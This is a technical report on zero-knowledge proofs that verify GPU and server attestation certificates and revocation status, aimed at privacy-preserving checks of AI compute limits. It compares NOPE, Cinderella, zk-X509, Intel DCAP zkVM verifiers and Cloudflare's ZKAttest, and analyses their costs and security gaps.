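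They reduced this in three ways. The first replaces a large number with a much smaller one that has the same remainder. For example, 51,277 is 5 × 10,000 + 1 × 1,000 + 2 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 7. Modulo 89, the number 10,000 leaves 32, 1,000 leaves 21 and 100 leaves 11, all of which anyone can compute in advance. Substituting them gives 5 × 32 + 1 × 21 + 2 × 11 + 7 × 10 + 7 = 280, and both 280 and 51,277 leave 13 modulo 89. The circuit used only additions and multiplications by constants for this step, so it added no constraints. The pieces of the number grow a little each time, though, and the circuit occasionally has to shrink them before they overflow.

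The second saving is in adding points. To add two points on the curve, you draw a line through them, find the third point where it meets the curve and reflect that point in the horizontal axis. In NOPE, the prover supplies the answer, and the circuit checks that it lies on the curve and that its reflection lies on the line. This takes 5 multiplications instead of 23. Finally, the prover does some extra work outside the circuit so that the signature equation can use 128-bit multipliers instead of 256-bit ones, which halves the number of steps. An ECDSA check then takes only three to four times as much work as an RSA check.

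The table shows how the improvements add up for a domain such as example.com. DeStefano and colleagues estimated some of the values from a model fitted to their measurements.

| Techniques | Constraints (millions) | Proving time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods | 10.15 | 486 s | 17.8 GB |
| With NOPE's proof statement | 5.33 | 255 s | 9.4 GB |
| With its parsing | 3.60 | 173 s | 6.3 GB |
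| With its signature checks | 1.19 | 57 s | 2.1 GB |
| With minor improvements | 1.13 | 54 s | 2.0 GB |

The overall reduction in constraints is nearly ninefold, but a chip owner probably couldn't get all of it. In NOPE's statement, the domain owner uses its private key as an input to the proof, which avoids proving a signature made with that key. A GPU's private keys stay inside the chip, so its owner has to prove the signature. The remaining steps reduce the constraints from 5.33 million to 1.13 million, a factor of 4.7.

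### Cinderella's speed, setup and revocation check

Cinderella's proofs are 288 bytes long. *Anastasia* (Yamamoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take milliseconds to verify but hundreds of seconds to produce, and that the proving keys are gigabytes in size. It also quotes a technical report from the standards body ETSI, which puts the time at up to nine minutes for complex policies and recommends preparing proofs offline, typically once a day. That would be too slow for logging in to a website from a phone, but fast enough for a quarterly report on computing.

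To show that a certificate is unrevoked, the prover in Cinderella feeds a signed OCSP response into the circuit, which checks it against a separate template. The policy also sets the date on which the certificate must be unrevoked. A website must check that a certificate is unrevoked now, while the reader of a signed email must check that it was unrevoked when the sender signed. A usage report is like the email, because the chip signs it first and someone checks it later. But using the status at the time of checking is probably safer, because a manufacturer may discover only in April that a key leaked in February.

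Both Cinderella and NOPE need a trusted setup, a one-time calculation that produces the keys for making and checking proofs. The setup uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can later prove false statements. NOPE points out that DNSSEC already has a trusted committee that holds key ceremonies. Two rival states have no such committee, and neither would let the other run the setup alone. They could run it jointly, since the result is safe as long as at least one participant destroys its share of the secret. But in both systems, any change to the circuit, such as accepting a new certificate layout, requires a new setup. Some newer proof systems need only one setup for all circuits, or none.

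### zk-X509: the same checks as an ordinary program

In *zk-X509*, Bak (2026) wrote the certificate checks in Rust and ran them in a zkVM called SP1. The system lets someone register a blockchain address as belonging to a certified person without revealing who that person is. Bak's main example is South Korea, where about 20 million people use X.509 certificates for banking and government services.

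The program makes six checks:

1. Every signature in the chain is valid, up to an approved root.
2. No certificate in the chain has expired.
3. The user controls the certificate's private key.
4. The issuer has not revoked the certificate.
5. The proof belongs to one blockchain address, so nobody else can copy and use it.
6. The proof contains a correctly computed uniqueness tag.

For the third check, the user's computer signs a challenge containing the address and the time, and the program verifies that signature. The private key never enters the proof. The same approach would work for a GPU that signs its usage report instead of a challenge. zk-X509 therefore tries to do everything a threshold proof must do for one chip, except add up the counters.

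#### Hiding the issuing authority

The root authority behind a user's certificate could reveal the user's country, so zk-X509 hides which approved root was used. The operator puts hashes of all approved root keys into a Merkle tree and publishes the Merkle root. The program shows that the user's chain ends at a key in the tree. With 16 authorities, this membership check takes four hashes.

Hiding which authority issued a certificate gives less privacy when one authority issued most of them. Bak gives the example of a system that accepts certificates from Korea, Estonia and Germany, which have 20 million, 1.3 million and 46 million holders. An observer who always guesses Germany is right 68 per cent of the time. With AI chips, an observer who always guesses Nvidia would be right even more often, because Nvidia sells most of them.

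The system also publishes each certificate's expiry time so registrations can lapse automatically. Bak acknowledges that this may narrow down which authority issued the certificate, and suggests rounding the time in future. If every GPU certificate had a slightly different expiry time, publishing it would reveal almost as much as publishing the serial number. A fleet proof can keep the expiry time private and show only that it is later than the date of the proof.

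#### Weaknesses in the tag and the chain check

The uniqueness tag is a hash of the user's signature on a fixed message, together with a number that identifies the registration slot. Bak argues that the same key always produces the same signature, so nobody can obtain a second tag for the same slot. That is true of RSA signatures in the format the system uses, but not of ECDSA, where the signer picks a number for each signature and a different number gives a different valid signature. The RFC 6979 standard describes how to derive this number from the key and the message, but someone checking the signature cannot tell whether the signer followed it.

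Anyone can make a second ECDSA signature from a valid one without the private key. If (*r*, *s*) is valid, so is (*r*, *m* − *s*), where *m* is the order of the curve's base point, because the change turns the point *P* in the signature equation into its mirror image, which has the same first coordinate. Unless the circuit rejects one of the two forms, every chip has two tags, and the owner can count an idle chip twice. Computing the tag inside the chip from a fused secret avoids both problems.

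The chain check may have a more serious gap. Bak's protocol checks the signatures and dates of intermediate certificates, but its listed steps do not include checking that those certificates are authorized to issue others. If the code also omits this check, it has the bug that Cinderella warns about, and any certified user could sign certificates for made-up people and get a new tag for each one.

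#### Verifying and scanning the revocation list

Earlier designs that leave revocation to the prover's computer depend on that computer to report the list honestly. In zk-X509, the user supplies the authority's whole revocation list as a private input. The program checks that the list comes from the authority that issued the user's certificate, that the date of the proof falls within the list's validity period, and that the authority's signature on the list is genuine. It scans the list for the certificate's serial number only after these checks pass. Users can't delete their own entries, because that would invalidate the signature.

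Users can, however, choose which revocation list to supply. Someone whose certificate was revoked this morning can use yesterday's list until it expires, typically 24 to 72 hours after issue for Korean authorities. The program also skips the revocation check entirely if the user supplies an empty list, and none of its 13 public outputs shows whether the check was skipped.

The second version of the paper, dated 31 March 2026, includes a remedy alongside this design. An operator puts the revoked serial numbers into a sorted Merkle tree and publishes its root. The root becomes one of the public outputs, and the blockchain program rejects any proof that uses a different root. This is not quite consistent with the description of the list scan, which still says that no data about the list becomes public, and the two descriptions may come from different stages of the design. For a threshold proof,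 the Merkle tree design is clearly better because it makes the verifier's digest *D* a public input, though it requires trusting whoever builds the tree to do so correctly.

Both designs check only whether the user's own certificate has been revoked. A fleet proof also has to check the certificates above the chip's own in the chain. If a factory's provisioner key leaked, a thief could certify any number of imaginary GPUs, and the manufacturer's main defence would be to revoke the provisioner's certificate.

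#### What the cycle counts cover

The computation needed for a zkVM proof depends mainly on the number of cycles, roughly the processor instructions the program executes. Bak measured the cycle count for the simplest kind of certificate chain, in which the root directly signs the user's certificate.

| Certificate type | Cycles (millions) |
|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256 | 11.8 |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 17.4 |
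| RSA, with a revocation list of one entry | 23.2 |
| ECDSA on P-384 | 47.8 |

Each figure covers three signature checks: on the certificate, the challenge and the message behind the tag. The third row also includes a check of the signature on the list. Signature checks account for about 99 per cent of the cycles in the basic RSA case, so parsing adds very little. Parsing was difficult in circuits, but a zkVM program can follow length bytes as an ordinary program does.

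One P-256 signature check takes about 3.9 million cycles, and each additional certificate in the chain adds about as many. The revocation list in the test was under a kilobyte, and checking its signature took nearly all of the 5.8 million cycles used to process it. Real lists can reach a megabyte, and the program must hash and scan the whole list. Nvidia's GPUs would need different code because their revocation checks use OCSP, which zk-X509 does not support.

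For the P-256 case, one table in the paper lists a proving time of about five minutes on an Apple M1 processor, and another lists 102 seconds on a multi-core processor. Bak estimates one to two minutes on a GPU. Checking the proof on the blockchain then takes about 300,000 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work.

### The cost of P-384

Nvidia's certificates use P-384, which takes the most computation of any type in the table. Bak calls the amount unexpected, but four times as much as P-256 seems about right for ordinary software. P-384's numbers are 1.5 times as long, so each multiplication takes about 2.25 times as much work, and a signature check needs 1.5 times as many multiplications. Together, these make a check about 3.4 times as much work before any overheads.

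zkVMs can avoid much of this work with precompiles, special circuits for common cryptographic operations. Succinct's *Precompiles*, the documentation from SP1's developer, explains that programmers use them by substituting modified versions of standard Rust libraries. Support has favoured the smaller curves that blockchains use. An early-2025 list from Succinct has precompiles for P-256 and several other curves but none for P-384. The developer of a competing zkVM, RISC Zero, describes 256-bit curve instructions. Venus, a zkVM from the company Cysic, has an instruction that multiplies 384-bit numbers modulo a prime. A programmer could build a P-384 check from it, but there seem to be no published timings for one.

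zkVMs are already used to check P-384 certificate chains from Amazon's cloud, AWS. It offers sealed virtual machines called Nitro Enclaves, which produce signed attestation documents much like a GPU's. AWS signs the documents with P-384, and according to Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations*, all the certificates behind them use P-384 and SHA-384, as Nvidia's chain does. The blockchain company Espresso Systems started proving these checks in SP1 because a change in Ethereum's gas charges had made it infeasible to run them directly on some blockchains, according to its *zk attestation verification*.

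According to the documentation of *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator*, an Ethereum library that checks attestations directly, checking one from scratch uses about 63 million gas. That is roughly 200 times the gas needed to check a zk-X509 proof.

Android phones are the closest case to a GPU, because the certified key is also inside a device. Yamamoto and colleagues built a prototype that proves a phone's key is in secure hardware without revealing which phone it is. Their example chain has five certificates, as Nvidia's does. The top two have 4,096-bit RSA signatures, the third has a P-384 signature and the bottom two have P-256. A Google Pixel 9a takes about 30 seconds to prove a two-level P-256 chain. The circuit cannot yet handle the other signature types, and proofs of revocation status are also future work.

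The phone certificates partly make up for the missing revocation check by expiring quickly. In the example, the secure chip's certificate is valid for only 25 days, so a stolen key would soon be useless without a renewal. A manufacturer of AI chips could do the same by issuing new certificates every quarter, but it would then have regular contact with every chip or its owner.

### A fleet of 1,000 chips

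Suppose an owner has 1,000 GPUs, all certified by one factory key. Each GPU has four certificates below the trusted root and has signed a usage report. The table shows the number of signature checks with and without sharing, ignoring revocation.

| Signature on | Every chain checked in full | Shared certificates checked once |
|---|---|---|
| Model certificate | 1,000 | 1 |
| Provisioner certificate | 1,000 | 1 |
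| Device identity certificates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attestation certificates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Usage reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,002 |
| Cycles, at 15.9 million each | 80 billion | 48 billion |

The cycle count uses a third of Bak's P-384 figure for each signature. Sharing saves only 40 per cent because each GPU has two certificates of its own. If ten factory keys had certified the fleet, the total would rise only to 3,011.

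In a zkVM, a program can check the two shared certificates first and keep the provisioner's key in memory. If the owner makes a separate proof for each chip, an initial proof can check the shared certificates and put the provisioner keys into a small Merkle tree. Each chip's proof then shows that its issuer is in the tree. Bak estimates that a Merkle proof takes about 40,000 cycles, roughly 1/400 as many as a P-384 check. The Ethereum library for Nitro attestations similarly lets users verify each issuing certificate beforehand, but without zero knowledge. The stored result must not be used after the certificate expires or is revoked, so a fleet proof has to recheck the issuers' dates and revocation status each quarter.

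At the speeds that Bak reports for ordinary processors, 48 billion cycles would take between 5 and 14 days on one machine. That is probably too high, because small proofs have fixed overhead that a large one would spread out. The owner of an AI fleet also has better hardware. The GPU estimate, scaled up to a fleet of 20,000 chips, comes to roughly 56 to 113 days on a single GPU, or 14 to 27 hours on a hundred. That is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the fleet's computing capacity over a quarter. Signature checks are therefore practical even with today's general-purpose tools, and a purpose-built circuit using NOPE's techniques should need less computation.

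#### What aggregation saves

Memory is a tighter limit than time for a purpose-built circuit. NOPE's example covers three signatures (two ECDSA and one RSA) and needs 2 gigabytes. At that rate, a single circuit that checks three signatures for each of 1,000 GPUs would need at least 2 terabytes, and more for P-384. Yamamoto and colleagues had the same problem on phones and solved it by making a separate proof for each certificate.

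With aggregation, the owner makes many small proofs, possibly on different machines, and then one more proof that all the small ones are valid. The verifier checks only the last one. On a blockchain, this would reduce the charge for 1,000 proofs from about 300 million gas to about 300,000. It would make little difference to a regulator. In Groth16, the proof system that NOPE uses, each proof is 128 bytes and takes 1 to 4 milliseconds to check, so 1,000 separate proofs total 128 kilobytes and take at most four seconds to check.

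A threshold proof needs the final step to add up the counters without revealing them. Each chip's proof can publish a commitment to its counter, such as a hash of the counter and a random number. The final proof takes the counters and random numbers as private inputs, checks them against the commitments, and shows that the sum is below the limit. The verifier still receives 1,000 uniqueness tags, about 32 kilobytes in total.

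Aggregation does not reduce the 3,002 signature checks, and it adds the work of checking the small proofs inside the last one. The firmware that produces the usage reports could perhaps give each GPU an attestation key on a curve that matches the proof system's arithmetic. Checking the signatures on those reports would then take little computation, leaving 2,002 checks on P-384. Each chip would still need two of these, because Nvidia's factory key and the GPU's fused identity key both sign with P-384.

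## Proofs that an Intel server's attestation is valid and current

Blockchain companies already use proofs of this kind for Intel's server processors. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates part of a program, called an enclave, from the machine's owner, and TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) does the same for a whole virtual machine. Both can produce a signed attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. A blockchain can use a quote to confirm that genuine hardware ran a computation off the blockchain, but checking a quote directly on Ethereum is expensive. Several companies therefore check the quote in a zkVM and give the blockchain only the resulting proof.

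The signatures work much as they do on a GPU. Checking that the attestation is current is harder, because a program in a zkVM has no clock or network connection. It has only the files the prover supplies, and a dishonest prover will choose whichever signed files suit it.

### Inputs and checks

datachainlab's *zkDCAP* is an open-source program for RISC Zero's zkVM, based on Intel's own verification library. It takes a quote, the prover's statement of the current time, and a bundle of files that Intel publishes. The table lists the certificates and files involved, with the lifetimes given in Automata's *DCAP Services*, a guide from a company that runs a similar verifier.

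| File | Contents | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Processor certificate (inside the quote) | the public key of one processor or server | 7 years |
| Root and issuing certificates | Intel's own public keys | 7 to 30 years |
| Root revocation list | revoked issuing certificates | 1 year |
| Processor revocation list | revoked processor certificates | 30 days |
| Security-level data | which firmware versions are safe on a processor model | 30 days |
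| Quoting-enclave identity | how to recognise the Intel enclave that signs quotes | 30 days |

The quoting enclave is a small Intel program on the server. It generates the attestation key, and the processor's certified key then signs a report containing a hash of that key. Intel (2023), in its manual for TDX attestation, lists the checks that its library makes:

1. The signatures from Intel's root down to the processor certificate are valid.
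2. The processor certificate is not on the revocation list.
3. Intel signed the supporting files, and none of the certificates behind those signatures has been revoked.
4. The processor's certified key signed the quoting enclave's report, and the hash in the report matches the attestation key.
5. The quoting enclave is one that Intel approved.
6. The attestation key signed the quote.
7. The firmware versions in the quote are acceptable according to the security-level data.

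The verifier has to check the rest of the quote itself, including whether debugging is off and whether the quote contains the expected nonce.

If the verifier already trusts the root, these steps require nine signature checks. Six cover Intel's issuing certificates, revocation lists and other supporting files, which are the same for every server of one model under one issuing key. The other three are specific to each server and cover its certificate, the enclave's report and the quote. Nvidia's present system would need four checks specific to each GPU, because Nvidia signs a separate status answer for each chip. Intel's signatures also use P-256, which takes about a quarter as much zkVM computation as Nvidia's P-384.

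The revocation list is also better for privacy. Anyone can download it from Intel without naming a processor, so Intel does not learn which servers a proof covers.

Downloading a list in advance also lets the prover keep an old copy. This is normal practice, since Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* requires production systems to cache these files and forbids fetching them for every check.

### A false clock

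Suppose a revocation list expires on day 30 and the prover uses it on day 200. An ordinary program would read the computer's clock and reject the list, but a zkVM program has to get the date from the prover, who can falsely give it as day 20.

zkDCAP avoids relying on that answer. It calculates the period during which all the files were valid together and puts this period in the public output. If file *j* is valid from *a*ⱼ to *b*ⱼ, the output contains

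start = max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …) and end = min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …).

For example, the revocation list might be valid from day 0 to day 30, the security-level data from day 5 to day 35, and the enclave identity from day 8 to day 38. These three are all valid from day 8 to day 30, and so is the whole set if the other files are valid throughout that time. The blockchain checks whether the time of its latest block falls within this period, so on day 31 it rejects the proof, whatever date the prover gave the program.

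A blockchain prover needs a range of times because it cannot know exactly when its proof will reach the chain. The parties to a quarterly limit on computing would know the date in advance, so they could make it a public input and have the circuit show that every file was valid on that date. The verifier would see the date, so the prover could not lie about it, and the exact start and end times would stay private.

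### A list that is valid but out of date

Even with a correct clock, a verifier can accept a revoked key if the revocation list is unexpired but older than the revocation. Suppose the prover downloads a list on day 0 that expires on day 30. On day 10, Intel learns that someone has stolen a processor's key, revokes its certificate and publishes a new list. The thief keeps using the list from day 0. The stolen key passes for another 20 days because the old list has Intel's genuine signature, doesn't include the key's certificate and hasn't expired by the verifier's clock.

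A careful thief would get a longer gap by saving a new copy every day. Intel sets the expiry date 30 days after the download, so the copy from day 9 would last until day 39, which gives a gap of 29 days. A verifier who checks only expiry dates should therefore plan for a gap of almost 30 days, whenever the revocation happens.

To close the gap, the verifier must require a list issued after the revocation. It may not know when Intel last revoked something, but it can set a maximum age for the list. If lists can be at most two days old, a copy saved just before the revocation on day 10 is rejected from day 12.

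zkDCAP's output doesn't directly support such a rule. The start of the overlap is the *latest* issue date among the files, so security-level data from day 25 would hide a revocation list from day 0. The end of the overlap is more informative. If the verifier insists that the overlap last until at least day 40, no 30-day list from before day 10 can pass. This is a fragile workaround, however. It relies on Intel keeping the lifetime at exactly 30 days, and it would reject honest provers whenever the yearly root list had less than the required time left.

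A better solution is to output something that identifies the revocation list. Intel's manual suggests that a verifier without a trusted clock compare the list's number with a reference value, but zkDCAP's documented output does not include this number. For a fleet proof, the verifier could go further and choose the list itself by downloading Intel's list on the agreed date, giving the owner a copy, and using its hash as the digest *D*. The owner could then prove absence from that list only.

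Researchers extracted a genuine attestation key in an attack called TEE.fail and built a bot that used the key to sign fake quotes. One forged quote passed Automata's on-chain verifier on a test network, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel then updated its revocation lists, but warned that the fake quotes would still pass in the bot's sample verification tool, which contained an old list. It asked everyone who verifies quotes to get a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025. A verifier that had downloaded its list the day before and waited for it to expire could have accepted the bot's quotes until 8 December.

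### Files that are new but describe old updates

Another problem is that security-level data downloaded today can omit a year of security updates. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the hardware, firmware and software on which security depends. When Intel fixes a flaw in the TCB, it raises a counter called the TCB evaluation data number and publishes new data that marks unpatched machines as out of date. It also keeps signing the previous data to give data centres time to install the fix.

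This grace period has grown. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, writes that versions valid at the same time used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel kept the old data valid for up to six months after an update in March 2024, and for twelve months after one in November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation services, but an Intel forum moderator, Scott_R_Intel, confirms the twelve months in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. Users can request "early" or "standard" data, and Intel sends the standard version by default. The standard version is the newest one whose update is at least twelve months old.

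Both versions get a new expiry date at each download, so the date can't distinguish them. zkDCAP therefore outputs the lowest evaluation number among the files it used. If the security-level data has number 17 and the enclave identity has number 19, the output is 17. A verifier that requires 19 rejects the proof, so the prover can't hide an old file by including a new one.

The verifier still needs a reliable source for the latest number. datachainlab's blockchain software stores the highest number that any operator has reported from Intel. As long as one operator keeps fetching the newest data, all the others have to use it. Since April 2025, Intel has also published a signed list of the current numbers, so a verifier can check the latest number against Intel's root key.

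This check would not have caught the stolen key in the earlier example. The evaluation number rises when Intel publishes a security update, but not when it revokes one processor's certificate. A prover can therefore combine the newest security-level data with a 29-day-old revocation list and still get the highest evaluation number. A threshold proof must show both that the evaluation number meets a minimum and that the revocation list is recent.

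The length of the grace period is a policy choice. In its guidance, Intel advises data-centre operators to make the most of it by downloading the old data the day before the new version appears and using it until it expires. That is reasonable for a cloud company with thousands of servers to patch, but it could weaken a limit on computing. If a firmware flaw let owners reset their chips' counters, a twelve-month grace period would allow four quarters of false reports from chips that still passed as up to date. The parties would probably want a shorter grace period for flaws that affect the counter.

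### Automata's verifiers and their costs

Unlike datachainlab, Automata stores Intel's certificates, revocation lists and security-level data on the blockchain itself, so provers and verifiers can work from one public copy. The software for this store can reject expired lists and revoked certificates. However, the copy is only as recent as the last upload, so someone has to add each new list promptly. By default, the verifier uses Intel's standard evaluation number, though the caller can specify another.

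Users can have the blockchain check the whole quote or only a zero-knowledge proof. According to Automata's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP*, the proofs can come from three zkVMs (RISC Zero, SP1 and Pico), and the software runs on more than 20 networks. The table compares the gas costs with those for two other Intel projects and for Amazon's Nitro attestations.

| Attestation and source | Date of figures | Gas without a proof | Gas with a proof | Proving time |
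|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Automata | April 2025 | about 4 million | 300,000 | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Intel SGX, *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers* | November 2025 | 8.0 million | not tested | not tested |
| Intel SGX, *Leverage Zero Knowledge* | undated | not given | about 250,000 | 8 hours |
| AWS Nitro, Espresso Systems | undated | 63 million | about 260,000 | not given |

*Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) measured a 4-kilobyte quote, and its total rises to 12.55 million gas with the registration of a new verifier. The direct charges for Intel quotes have probably fallen since, because Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade in December 2025 added a built-in check for P-256 signatures, which Automata's newer version supports.

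The charge for checking a proof is nearly the same in every row, because the blockchain checks only a short final proof of fixed size. Using a proof cuts the charge about 13-fold for Automata. Espresso Systems reports a cut of about 240-fold for Nitro, where direct checking costs much more.

The proving times are for very different equipment. The eight hours in *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* are for a 64-core server processor without a GPU, while Automata's two to five minutes are for Bonsai, a remote proving service run by RISC Zero. At Bonsai's speed, separate proofs for 20,000 servers would take 28 to 69 days one after another, or less than a day on a hundred such provers. Checking the shared files only once could shorten this.

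Using a remote proving service would defeat the purpose for a chip owner who wants to keep the processor's certificate secret, because the service needs the full quote, including the certificate, to generate the proof. The final proof hides the certificate from the verifier, but the company running the service has seen it.

A verifier also has to reject proofs made with versions of the zkVM's proof system that have known security flaws. Otherwise, an owner could use a flawed version to forge a proof that a revoked key is valid. Each proof begins with a short code for the version that made it. If someone finds a security flaw in a version, the zkVM's operator can freeze that version, and Automata's contract then rejects its proofs.

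### What the public output reveals

Most of these projects are designed to make verification take little computation, and they have little need for privacy. Their public outputs reveal far more than the owner of an AI fleet would want to disclose.

zkDCAP outputs the whole body of the quote, which includes hashes of the software and whatever data that software attached. It also outputs a six-byte code for the processor's family, model and platform type, the machine's update status, and the Intel security advisories that apply to it. Such a list would tell an attacker which flaws to try. Automata's output also contains the quote body, the processor code, the status and the advisories.

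The output doesn't include the processor's certificate, so the verifier can't read a serial number from it. This protection is incidental, and the output has no uniqueness tag to show when two quotes came from the same server. A fleet proof needs such a tag, although a blockchain that only checks whether a result came from genuine hardware does not.

The end of the overlap can show when the prover downloaded its oldest file, because Intel counts the 30 days from each download. Two proofs with exactly the same start and end probably used the same cache, which suggests that they came from the same owner.

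A fleet proof could avoid most of this by proving that each chip meets certain conditions instead of outputting its details. The verifier would set the date, the minimum update number and the list of approved firmware as public inputs alongside *D*, and the circuit would check each chip against them. The processor models, update statuses and software hashes would stay private.

Rezabek and colleagues considered a simpler way to hide a cloud server's certificates, in which the protected virtual machine checks them itself and reveals only whether they pass. They prefer a zero-knowledge proof because outsiders can verify it. But they expect it to be hard to persuade cloud companies to publish the lists of root certificates that the proof needs.

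### Where revocation checks went missing

Auditors have repeatedly found mistakes in the parts of these systems that handle dates and revocation. Trail of Bits' *Automata* (2025), an eight-week security review, found 13 issues, three of high severity. Some could occur even when the signatures were valid: the software accepted expired and irrelevant revocation lists, its check of the root list could be bypassed, and the RISC Zero and SP1 versions could accept expired certificates.

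zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that a separate library for checking Intel quotes, written by the company Phala, lacked revocation checks. A zkVM proof built on such a library would accept revoked keys.

Revocation can also fail when another component stores the result of an earlier, correct check. OpenZeppelin (2025) audited contracts for Jovay, a blockchain from Ant Digital that uses Automata's software. To save gas, Jovay's contracts store attestation keys that have passed full verification. When a stored key signs another quote, the contracts check only that signature. If Intel later revokes the processor's certificate, the contracts still accept the stored key until their owner removes it manually.

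In 2026, the bug-reporting platform Immunefi published a report that a verifier for AWS Nitro attestations could trust a certificate again after the verifier's operator had marked it as revoked. The fault appears to be fixed. A later security review, Cantina's *Coinbase: Proof Contracts Update*, describes a separate record of revoked certificates and reports that the developers also fixed a remaining gap that had prevented them from revoking a certificate before the system had trusted it.

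A revocation therefore has to take effect in every component that accepts keys, including any that store earlier results. A fleet proof would have several such components if the owner checked shared certificates once, proved chips separately and then combined the proofs. The safest design is probably to make the same digest *D* a public input to each proof and have the last proof check that the digests match. An owner who saved a proof from before a revocation could then no longer include it in the total.

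## Cloudflare's proof that a key is on a trusted list

If a verifier already has a list of every acceptable key, the prover only has to show that its key is on the list, so the verifier does not need certificate chains. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built such a proof in 2021 for the USB tokens that people use to log in to websites.

Cloudflare wanted an alternative to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A visitor would touch a USB token to sign a message with the token's attestation key, which a bot without a token could not do. But the certificate for that key identifies the token's make and model, which helps a website track the visitor. Cloudflare's *Introducing Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Private Web Attestation with Cross/Multi-Vendor Hardware* (2021) describes a proof that the signature came from some key on a published list, without showing which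 one. The company rejected general-purpose proof systems because they needed too much code and computation for a web browser.

The design comes from Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021), in *ZKAttest*, and has two halves. One shows that a hidden key made the signature, and the other shows that the same hidden key is on the list. They are joined by a Pedersen commitment, which fixes a value *v* without revealing it:

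*C* = *v*·*G* + *ρ*·*H*.

*G* and *H* are fixed points on an elliptic curve, and *ρ* is a random number. Anyone can add two commitments to get a commitment to the sum of their values, without knowing the values.

### The signature half

The usual ECDSA check computes *P* = (*e*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q* from the signature (*r*, *s*), the message hash *e* and the public key *Q*. Multiplying by *s*/*r* and rearranging gives

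*Q* = *z*·*P* − (*e*/*r*)·*G*, with *z* = *s*/*r*.

The prover publishes *P* and hides *z* and *Q*. *P* is a random multiple of *G* chosen for this one signature, so it reveals nothing about the key. The number *z* has to stay secret because anyone who knew it could calculate *Q* from the formula.

The hard part is showing that a hidden point *Z* equals *z*·*P*. The prover picks a random number *α* and commits to the points *α*·*P* and (*α* − *z*)·*P*. A coin toss decides what it must reveal. On heads, it reveals *α*, and the verifier checks the first point. On tails, it reveals *α* − *z* and proves in zero knowledge that the first point minus the second equals *Z*. Neither *α* nor *α* − *z* alone reveals *z*. A cheating prover can prepare for only one outcome, so it should get caught half the time, and 128 rounds should reduce its chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸. The coin tosses come from a hash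 of the prover's commitments, so the prover and verifier don't need to interact.

Adding hidden points requires arithmetic modulo the signature curve's own prime, which is why ECDSA takes so much computation in ordinary circuits. Faz-Hernández and colleagues avoid this by making the commitments on a second curve whose number of points equals that prime. Finding such a curve takes a few minutes of computing and only has to be done once. They publish a suitable curve for P-384, which Nvidia's certificates use, but their code supports only P-256.

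### The list half, for eight keys

The second half uses a method from *One-Out-of-Many Proofs* (Groth and Kohlweiss, 2015). Suppose the list has eight keys, *λ*₀ to *λ*₇, each treated as a single number, and the prover's key is *λ*₅. Its position, 5, is 101 in binary.

The prover commits to the three bits 1, 0 and 1, and to three random masks *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. The verifier then picks a random number *x*. For each bit *b*ⱼ, the prover answers with *f*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ·*x* + *a*ⱼ. Here the answers are

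*f*₁ = *x* + *a*₁, *f*₂ = *a*₂ and *f*₃ = *x* + *a*₃.

The masks are random, so the answers don't reveal the bits. A short extra proof shows that each committed bit is 0 or 1.

The verifier now calculates one product for each position on the list. It uses *f*ⱼ where the position has a 1 and *x* − *f*ⱼ where it has a 0. The last column gives the results for *x* = 10 and masks of 4, 7 and 2.

| Position | Bits | Product | Highest power of *x* | Example |
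|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | (−*a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂)(−*a*₃) | *x* | 24 |
| 1 | 001 | (−*a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂)(*x* + *a*₃) | *x*² | −144 |
| 2 | 010 | (−*a*₁)(*a*₂)(−*a*₃) | none | 56 |
| 3 | 011 | (−*a*₁)(*a*₂)(*x* + *a*₃) | *x* | −336 |
| 4 | 100 | (*x* + *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂)(−*a*₃) | *x*² | −84 |
| 5 | 101 | (*x* + *a*₁)(*x* − *a*₂)(*x* + *a*₃) | *x*³ | 504 |
| 6 | 110 | (*x* + *a*₁)(*a*₂)(−*a*₃) | *x* | −196 |
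| 7 | 111 | (*x* + *a*₁)(*a*₂)(*x* + *a*₃) | *x*² | 1,176 |

Only the prover's own position produces *x*³. The verifier sees the numbers in the last column but not the formulas, so it can't tell which position that is.

Next, the verifier subtracts each listed key from the committed key, which gives eight commitments to the differences *λ*₅ − *λ*ᵢ. It multiplies each commitment by the product for that position and adds the results. The difference at position 5 is zero, so the *x*³ term disappears and the total has the form *d*₀ + *d*₁*x* + *d*₂*x*². The prover could work out *d*₀, *d*₁ and *d*₂ without knowing *x*, and it had to commit to them before it saw *x*. The verifier checks that these three terms make up the whole total.

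If the hidden key were not on the list, some multiple of *x*³ would remain. The prover's three numbers could then match the total for at most three of the about 2²⁵⁶ possible values of *x*.

For a list of eight keys, the prover sends 12 commitments and 10 numbers, each 32 bytes, for a total of 704 bytes. Doubling the list adds 224 bytes. The verifier still has to process the whole list, doing about two multiplications per key.

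### Speed, and a flaw in the proof

Cloudflare reported that its software generates a proof in a few seconds and verifies it in a few hundred milliseconds. The *ZKAttest* paper reports slightly longer times of up to ten seconds to prove and half a second to verify, with no appreciable slowdown for lists of up to several thousand keys. The code ran in a web browser, which is slow for this kind of arithmetic.

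The half-second depends on the verifier checking only 20 of the 128 rounds, chosen at random. Faz-Hernández and colleagues put the chance of a successful forgery at 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and considered that acceptable because a website can limit how often someone tries.

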